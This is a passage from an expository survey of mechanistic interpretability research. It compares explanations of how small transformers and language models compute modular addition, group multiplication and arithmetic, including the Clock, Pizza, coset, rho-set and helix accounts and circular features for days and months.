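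If the phases for a and b vary independently, the neurons depend on four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this shape in networks that received the two embeddings side by side in one vector instead of added together. Four components each explained about a quarter of the variance. A torus has a separate point for every pair of inputs. On a disc, some pairs share a point, as (10, 4) and (11, 5) share the center in the 12-hour dial example. The neurons can still compute the sum from a torus. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) states that, for ReLU neurons with independent random phases and an odd prime modulus, the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

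### Whether the Clock occurs in practice

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues stated these two cases as a theorem. It assumes that all the neurons in a group are simple neurons with the same frequency, that their phases for a and b have the same probability distribution, and that the phases can vary over a continuous range. If the two phases of every neuron are equal, the group forms a disc. Otherwise it forms a torus. They conclude that the Clock cannot occur under these assumptions. Because they find that the assumptions nearly always hold, they also conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

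The theorem's first assumption rules out the Clock. A simple neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, but the Clock's attention layer would supply products of the two. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on how closely real neurons match the formula for a simple neuron.

To test this on many networks, they trained 703 of each architecture on addition modulo 59, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text could mean 703 in total. For every neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs (a, b) that activated it most strongly. If the neuron has equal phases, a and b are equal. They then compared the architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They also applied it to the two measures from 2023, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

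| Architectures compared | Strongest input pairs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and normal attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and normal attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Side-by-side embeddings and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Side-by-side embeddings and normal attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

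In every column, the two kinds of attention network are closer to each other than to anything else. The first column supports the claim that their neurons have similar phases. A separate test on networks with one to three layers counted the holes in the shapes that groups of neurons form and again found mostly discs in the first layer of both kinds of attention network.

The second column is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. The appendix says that the two attention architectures are very close by every measure, but its table labels the 0.775 a very strong difference. The appendix also concludes that both architectures are far from adding the embeddings, but the main text groups them with the networks that do add them.

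The new account explains some of the differences reported in 2023 better than others. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on a − b as the sign of a Pizza network, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neurons in the published Clock network were also most active when a and b were close together. Distance irrelevance varied widely among networks with normal attention, and their values overlapped with those of networks with constant attention. The values depended on how well a network's frequencies complemented one another and how far its neurons' phases differed. The accompanying waves that Yip and colleagues found can also make the logits of a network with a disc nearly independent of distance.

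The new account doesn't by itself explain Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33.4%, which is far too low for a network that only adds the two embeddings. The disc describes the neurons' values at the 3,481 real inputs, while gradients describe what happens when one embedding moves slightly away from its real value. Such a change can also alter the attention weights, so two networks can share a disc and still respond differently to it. The account also doesn't by itself explain why Model B kept perfect accuracy with three circles and Model A did not.

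There is also direct evidence of multiplication. Two attention heads in the network of Nanda and colleagues multiplied their inputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report that some first-layer neurons in networks with normal attention contain a wave in a + b. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to produce this wave in every neuron.

Their results therefore support a narrower claim than the one they make. In these networks, attention mostly adds the two points and multiplies only a little, and most of the remaining computation happens in the ReLU layer. The correction to Nanda and colleagues is also smaller than it first appears. On three of the five circles in their network, the MLP layer already had to compute the products. They found the cosine and sine of the summed angle after ReLU, which a disc before ReLU doesn't rule out. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter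 definition of the Clock, in which attention itself produces the summed angle, when they contrasted it with the Pizza.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms, but also notes that a 2025 paper unified them through the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

### When two algorithms count as the same

This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much multiplication the attention layer does, and partly about which differences matter. McCracken and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used "algorithm" to mean what a network does with a single frequency, whereas McCracken and colleagues use it to mean the whole network's strategy. They compare the difference to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue.

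McCracken and colleagues also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system: the problem it solves (computational), the steps it takes (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (implementational). They place their approximate theorem at the computational level. This is surprising for something they call an algorithm, since all networks that add correctly solve the same problem, whatever steps they take.

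The broader hypothesis of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, that all these networks compute one map from a torus to a circle, has a similar problem. The map takes the angles of a and b to the angle of their sum, which is modular addition written in angles. Any network that starts with circles and answers correctly therefore has to approximate it, and the Clock and the Pizza are the same at that level of description. Their finding about the disc is more informative because it could have turned out otherwise.

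Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that one has to fix a level of detail before asking whether two networks work the same way. Otherwise, networks can count as equivalent just because they give the same outputs. At a fixed level, two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they create variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then test whether activations are more similar among one network's variants than between the two networks' variants.

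They tried the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six procedures by hand and built 100 networks for each. Four procedures sorted the list and two counted its entries. The similarity score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method could detect that some procedures were more alike than others.

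Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear map can turn each network's activations into the other's. They did not test modular addition, but by their measure the two published attention networks would probably look similar before ReLU, since both have a disc. A disc and a torus probably would not, because a linear map can flatten the torus into the disc but cannot recover four coordinates from two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both shapes as versions of one solution because a linear map can turn the torus into the disc.

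## Group and modular multiplication

The integers under modular addition form a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set, such that (ab)c always equals a(bc), one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Researchers studied other groups to find out whether networks use the same kind of method for them. Two teams trained networks with the same design on the same groups but reached different conclusions about which algorithm the networks used.

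### Permutations and cosets

The permutations of n objects form the symmetric group Sₙ. S₃ has six members, each written as a list of where 1, 2 and 3 go. For example, 213 sends 1 to 2, sends 2 to 1 and leaves 3 alone. To multiply two permutations, we apply the one on the right first and then the one on the left. In 213 × 132, the number 1 stays 1 and then becomes 2, the number 2 becomes 3 and stays 3, and the number 3 becomes 2 and then 1. The product is 231. Multiplying in the other order gives 312, so order matters, unlike in addition.

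A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The two permutations that leave 3 in place, 123 and 213, form a subgroup of S₃. Multiplying both by the same permutation gives a coset, which is a left coset if that permutation is on the left and a right coset if it is on the right.

| Left cosets (same last entry) | Right cosets (3 in the same place) |
|---|---|
| 123, 213 | 123, 213 |
| 132, 312 | 132, 231 |
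| 231, 321 | 312, 321 |

### An algorithm that multiplies matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each member a of the group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, each permutation in S₃ is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Representations that don't break down into smaller ones are called irreducible, and each finite group has a limited number of them.

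The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU layer multiplies the two matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. The output weights hold ρ(c⁻¹) for each candidate answer c, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The logit for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is for c = ab. In the triangle example, the trace is 2 for the correct answer, 0 for answers off by a reflection, and −1 for answers off by a rotation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

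Chughtai and colleagues examined a network with one hidden layer trained on the group S₅, which has 120 members. The traces of two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number needed for the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the sign. All the active neurons fell into two groups, one for each representation.

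They could also recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations almost exactly. For the standard representation, removing the ρ(ab) component of the activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. The output weights also act linearly on the matrix's entries, so the entries are good candidates for linear features. But ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, and most of the rest depended on a or b alone. They did not explain how the ReLU layer multiplied the matrices.

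### How much different networks have in common

Chughtai and colleagues used the algorithm to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In the strong version, they learn the same ones. In the weak version, they follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. (These versions are unrelated to the weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis.)

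The results favoured weak universality. Networks trained on seven different groups all seemed to use the matrix algorithm, but the representations varied. Among 50 networks trained on S₅ from different random seeds, most learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, while others learned more. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but this was only roughly true. The "standard-sign" representation, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign, has four dimensions, like the standard one, but networks learned it much less often.

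Theory now explains part of this variation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that each neuron in a two-layer network almost always settles on a single irreducible representation (or a pair of complex conjugates). In groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a neuron settles on whichever representation happens to be ahead at the start of training. The proof assumes that neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU and that training includes every pair, so it doesn't address generalisation to new pairs. The result about which representation a neuron settles on also doesn't apply to S₅, where order matters. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it.

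### Coset circuits

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and came to a different conclusion. Before ReLU, each neuron's value is the sum of one number that depends on a and another that depends on b. They found that each number was nearly constant within each coset of some subgroup. They concluded that the networks compute which cosets the product belongs to and don't multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

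A neuron for S₃ shows how this could work. Suppose it has to detect whether the product ab ends in 3. This happens exactly when the position of 3 in a equals the last entry of b, so the neuron can compute

ReLU( position of 3 in a − last entry of b )

The first number depends only on a's right coset in the table above, and the second only on b's left coset. For 213 × 132, the neuron gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, and the product, 231, doesn't end in 3. For 132 × 213, it gives ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, although the product, 312, doesn't end in 3 either. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in this case. Both neurons output 0 only when the product ends in 3, and when either is active, it lowers the logits of all answers that end in 3.

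Nine such tests, one for each number in each place, identify the product. If each test were strictly on or off, a candidate's score would drop for every wrong entry. The table compares this method with the matrix algorithm for 213 × 132 = 231.

| Candidate answer | Trace in the matrix algorithm | Entries that match 231 |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 2 | 3 |
| 213, 132, 321 | 0 | 1 |
| 123, 312 | −1 | 0 |

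The number of matching entries is always the trace plus one, so logits that follow the traces are not evidence that a network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues proved more generally that the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the trace.

Stander and colleagues also ran interventions on 128 networks trained on S₅. Swapping the left and right embeddings reduced accuracy to 1%, and reversing the sign of one embedding reduced it to 0%, but reversing both signs had no effect. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced average loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. The drop makes sense if neurons detect cosets, because an absolute value equals the sum of two ReLUs with opposite inputs. They argued that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict it.

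### An explanation that combines the two

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. They call it a ρ-set, which is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. In S₃, the three corners of the triangle form a ρ-set, since every rotation or reflection moves each corner to a corner.

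Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the corners and let u be some fixed vector. In the explanation of Wu and colleagues, the neuron that tests for a final 3 computes

ReLU( u · vᵢ − u · vⱼ )

where i is the position of 3 in a and j is the last entry of b. This is the coset neuron from before, except that the dot products of u with the corners replace the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Each dot product is also a combination of entries of the triangle matrices, so the neuron uses a single representation as well. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties (a single representation and constant values on cosets) exactly when it has this ρ-set form.

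The new explanation also specifies details that the others left open. Stander and colleagues had not said which values a neuron should assign to the cosets, and had said only that its output weights should be lower for one coset. According to Wu and colleagues, one vector u determines the values for a whole group of neurons. The group has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors in the ρ-set, and that pair also determines the neuron's output weights.

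The size of the smallest ρ-set may also explain why the standard representation is more common than the standard-sign one. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the standard-sign one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across the representations of S₅, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learn the representation.

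### Testing explanations by proving accuracy

Wu and colleagues then asked whether an explanation was good enough to prove that a network is accurate without running it on every input. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The share of input pairs for which this holds is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

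They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Running all the inputs took 2.20 seconds per network on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and gave an accuracy bound of at least 95% for 45 networks, but 0% for about half. A proof based on cosets gave 0% for every network.

| Observation | Matrix algorithm | Coset circuits | ρ-sets |
|---|---|---|---|
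| Each neuron uses a single representation | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Neuron inputs are constant on cosets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Standard is more common than standard-sign | No | Not addressed | Yes |
| Proof of at least 95% accuracy | None | None | 45 of 100 networks |

A bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of those choices may have been too pessimistic. For many of the failed ρ-set proofs, however, Wu and colleagues found that the explanation didn't match the network. In some networks the vector u differed between neurons, and in others some of the pairs were missing. All 100 networks used single representations and had values that were constant on cosets, yet Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of them.

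They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset explanation, and the results went in the same direction as in the original experiments. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but results consistent with it were weak evidence for it.

### Multiplication modulo a prime

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime also form a group under multiplication. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies about equally, whereas those trained on addition use only a few. They did not try to work out the full algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* argues that multiplication appears to use all frequencies only because the numbers are in the wrong order.

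For p = 7, the powers of 3 modulo p, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 appears once. The exponent that gives a number is its discrete logarithm. Spacing the six exponents evenly around a circle gives each number an angle.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Angle | 0° | 120° | 60° | 240° | 300° | 180° |

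Multiplying numbers modulo 7 means adding their logarithms modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the logarithms add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which matches 20 = 2 × 7 + 6. The corresponding angles, 240° and 300°, add up to a full turn plus 180°, which is the angle for 6. A network can therefore multiply with the same methods that other networks use to add.

Now suppose the embedding contains the cosine and sine of each number's angle. With the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, both are waves at a single frequency. In the usual order, the cosines are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, and a Fourier transform of the cosines and sines spreads their energy over all three available frequencies, which receive 39%, 17% and 44%. Reordering the numbers doesn't change the embedding, but its single-frequency structure is visible only in the first order.

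*The Discrete-Log Clock* applies this to a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how concentrated the frequencies are, from 0 if they are all equally strong to nearly 1 if one dominates.

| Measure | Usual order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Important frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

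The pattern also appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of the random seeds for 113. This is convincing evidence about the features but weaker evidence about the algorithm, because the paper describes weights and activations without intervening on them, and single-frequency neurons are compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms.

### How the choice of order can hide structure

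Finding "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT also depended on choosing the right variable. In the multiplication network, the coordinates on the circle of logarithms are plausible linear features, but a researcher has to think of logarithms before looking for these coordinates. Probing the embedding for arbitrary features would not help much, because a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of 112 numbers embedded in 128 dimensions.

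Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how much the order of the answers affects when structure is detected during training. He trained 60 two-layer transformers to multiply modulo 59, 97 or 113. For each neuron, he averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer, then found the strongest frequency in these averages. He counted a network as organised once enough neurons shared the same strongest frequency. He applied this test to the same activations with the answers in discrete logarithm order, in numerical order and in random orders.

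Logarithm order reached the threshold first in all 60 networks, partly because untrained networks already score higher in that order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level in each order, logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each prime. For 59 and 97, organisation was usually detectable in logarithm order before the network could answer new pairs. A researcher using the usual order would often have concluded that nothing had formed yet.

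But an early signal does not necessarily indicate the final algorithm. Memorising the training pairs also came before generalisation in every run that generalised, and by a wider margin on average. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim that this kind of organisation causes grokking. Even the right mathematical framework can miss structure. For the group of 32 symmetries of a 16-sided polygon, he found that his measure ignored one-dimensional representations, which accounted for about half of the neurons' energy.

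### Numbers without an inverse

If the modulus is not prime, some nonzero numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. The matrix algorithm fails for an answer such as 12, because its last step needs the inverse of each candidate.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan et al., 2026) proposes that networks solve modular multiplication by sorting numbers into classes according to their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. If the modulus has no repeated prime factor, each class is a group with its own identity. In {2, 4}, the identity is 4, since 4 × 2 = 8 ≡ 2 and 4 × 4 = 16 ≡ 4 (mod 6). The network would first identify the class of the product and then use inverses within that class to score the candidates.

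The product 4 × 3 modulo 15 is in the class {3, 6, 9, 12}, whose identity is 6. The inverse of 12 in this class is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 6. The test for candidate 12 is therefore 4 × 3 × 3, which also leaves the identity, 6, so 12 gets the highest score.

Chen and colleagues looked for this method in a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). The embeddings of each class took up fewer dimensions than those of random sets of the same size, and one attention head's pattern followed the boundaries between classes. They then fitted the predicted traces to the logits of the candidates in the correct class.

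| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in the class | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 86.9% |
| 15 | 10 | 95.2% |
| 11 | 8 | 86.8% |
| 33 | 4 | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 99.4% |

The 99.4% is less impressive than it looks, because with two candidates there is only one difference between logits to explain. The fit is worst for the largest class, which contains the numbers with ordinary inverses. The original matrix algorithm should apply there without extension, yet more than a quarter of the variance remains unexplained. The comparison also leaves out candidates from other classes, so it doesn't test whether the network chooses the class first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational and leave the details of the MLP layer to later research.

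### An infinite group

In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (2026), Grigsby, Lin and colleagues cite the disagreement between Chughtai and Stander as a reminder that even experts disagree about what a model has learned. Their own goal was to use a transformer to find mathematical statements that they could then prove.

Grigsby and colleagues used the group of symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. The group is infinite, but every symmetry in it can be written as a sequence of reflections chosen from three basic ones, labeled 1, 2 and 3. Different sequences can give the same symmetry. For example, 121 and 212 are equal, and no shorter sequence gives the same result, so a shortest sequence for this symmetry can end in either 1 or 2. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to predict which reflections can come last in a shortest sequence,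 and another to predict which can come first.

When predicting the last reflection, the model's final position attended mostly to every second position. This pattern led the researchers to conjecture, and then prove, that in a shortest sequence of length n, the second-to-last reflection can also come last exactly when the reflections at some positions i and i + 2 are the same and i and n are both odd or both even. In 121, for example, the first and third reflections match, and i = 1 and n = 3 are both odd, so 2 can also come last.

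When predicting the first reflection, the model attended mostly to the beginning of the sequence. Grigsby and colleagues proved that the first six reflections are enough to determine the answer if the sequence is in a standard form (the shortest version, or the first in dictionary order if several are equally short). The model still did well when they hid everything after the first five reflections.

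Grigsby and colleagues found neither statement in the literature, but they think experts probably already know both. The proofs are about the group and don't depend on how the model works. Mathematicians have a step-by-step procedure for this group, but Grigsby and colleagues have not yet looked for a circuit in the transformer that carries it out.

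## Days, months and numbers as circles and spirals in language models

The small transformers in the last three sections were trained only on group operations or modular arithmetic, so it is not surprising that many of them arranged their inputs in circles. Language models trained on ordinary text also arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in circles. A circle takes up two dimensions, so it is unclear whether it counts as a linear feature.

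### Features that do not split into single directions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional feature is interesting only if it can't be split into two separate one-dimensional features.

They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift these lists so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

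1. a and b are statistically independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other.
2. The inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

A place's latitude and longitude might meet the first condition. A dog's breed might meet the second, because a dog of one breed has a value of zero for every other breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

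Points on a circle can still be reducible. Suppose a model placed the four seasons at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and each season were equally common. Knowing the first coordinate would not help predict the second, so this circle would amount to two independent yes-or-no features. With seven evenly spaced days, no rotation makes the two coordinates independent. If one day is at (1, 0), for example, a first coordinate of 1 means that the second must be 0, and a first coordinate of 0.62 means that the second is 0.78 or −0.78.

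Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to each condition. Their separability index is the least information that a and b share across all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. If seven equally common days lay on a perfect circle, the mixture index would be 2/7, since a line can pass through at most two of the points.

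To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, but the autoencoder can approximate a circle with many entries that point in similar directions. They therefore grouped the entries by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

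In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. Out of 1,000 groups, the circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two indices. Another way of combining the indices put the months 105th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

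### Arithmetic with days and months

Engels and colleagues then tested whether language models use the circles. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", which are modular addition problems in everyday language.

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

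Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. Llama and Mistral can do it, but they failed when the same problems were written as plain modular addition, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

For the interventions, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation at the word for the day to a point on a circle. They then moved the point to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. The test is strict because the averaging removes any other information about the day at that layer and position. They made 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months.

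In the early layers of both models, changing the circle to represent a different day had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last position.

Changing the circle found by the sparse autoencoder also shifted the model's answers, although the autoencoder was trained without weekday labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, this change put the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the circle fitted to labelled days. At layer 6, the circle fitted on layer 8 had almost no effect, but the autoencoder's circle still gave a margin of 2.32.

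Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, where no day lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which supports treating the two coordinates as one feature. In another test, the activations for "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and those for "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, so the circle seems to represent time continuously and not just as seven separate labels.

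These experiments are good evidence that the models use the circle to identify the starting day or month. They do not show how the models add the number of days or months to it.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to explain both how language models represent numbers and how they add them. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

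Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number a by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. A line and one circle together form a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and they call the whole structure a generalised helix. On a circle with period T, a has the angle 360° × a/T. To add two numbers, one can add their angles on each circle, as the table shows for 37 + 25 = 62.

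| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Sum of the angles | Angle of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 100 gives the approximate size. The numbers 62 and 162 fall at the same point on every circle but at different points on the line.

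To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on an addition problem with its first number changed, and replaced the activation at that number. They measured how much the replacement raised the logit of the answer to the original problem. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| Real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
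| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine main principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result is not just due to the formula's flexibility. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks (integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0), so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

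Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the model's behaviour better than 27 principal components did.

They concluded that all three models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. As they acknowledge, a Pizza network also computes the angle of the sum, although its MLP layer does so by numerical integration. Their formulas for the neurons in layers 14 to 18 consist mainly of separate waves in a and b. McCracken and colleagues found the same kind of sum in small modular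 addition networks, including some with no attention to multiply the inputs. The evidence therefore supports addition by angles, but does not specifically support the Clock.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that many neurons each apply a simple rule, and that the answers supported by several rules get the highest logits. On this account, the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise the answers. Lin and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for Othello-GPT.

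Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers do most of the remaining computation. From layer 16 onwards, a linear probe could accurately read the answer at the last position. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough for the model to answer correctly.

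One of these neurons, in layer 24, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of many wrong answers. Other neurons respond when the first number is even or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. A program assigned a neuron to a rule if the neuron's most activating prompts overlapped enough with the prompts that the rule predicted. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

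Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% to about 66% on average for prompts the rule applied to, and fell less for other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt had a much larger effect. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every training stage they examined.

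The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues found that more rule neurons applied, on average, to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, although they had expected that errors might occur because too few rules applied. The neurons raised the right answer's logit only slightly less on the incorrect prompts.

### How much each account explains

The two papers report high percentages, but the percentages measure different things.

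| What the researchers tested | Helix (GPT-J, addition) | Heuristics (Llama 3 8B, four operations) |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant components | 11 of 28 MLP layers give 95% of the effect of all MLP layers | The circuit gives 96% of the full model's performance |
| The relevant neurons | 1% of neurons are enough for 80% of prompts | About 1.5% per later layer are enough for high performance |
| The explanation of the neurons | Formulas give about 75% of the real neurons' performance | Rules classify 91% of the top neurons |

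The 96% shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but it doesn't show that those components apply heuristics. The 91% is a share of neurons rather than of behaviour, and the researchers chose the categories after looking at the neurons. Their main experiments also remove neurons without replacing them with the proposed rules.

Kantamneni and Tegmark substituted their formulas for the inputs to the top neurons and set all the other neurons to their averages. The formulas did 75% as well as the real top neurons, which were enough for only 80% of prompts, so the formulas alone would answer about 60%. This tests an explanation more directly, but it covers only addition in one model.

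The accounts also overlap, because the same neuron could count as evidence for both. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to a range of results resembles the peak of a long-period wave as a function of the result. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one of several methods working together, and they found the helix for a + b less important in Llama than in the other two models.

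The main difference is the intermediate result. If the model first builds a helix for a + b and then reads the answer from it, the computation has ordered steps, which a description of it as an unordered collection of rules leaves out. The patching results for this helix are good evidence for such steps in GPT-J. But they don't show that the earlier layers build the helix by one general method, and those layers could combine many local rules to build it.

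### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have explained a different calculation in more detail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text.

In one example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line has 42 characters. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it must compute the number of characters in the current line, the usual line width and the length of the next word.

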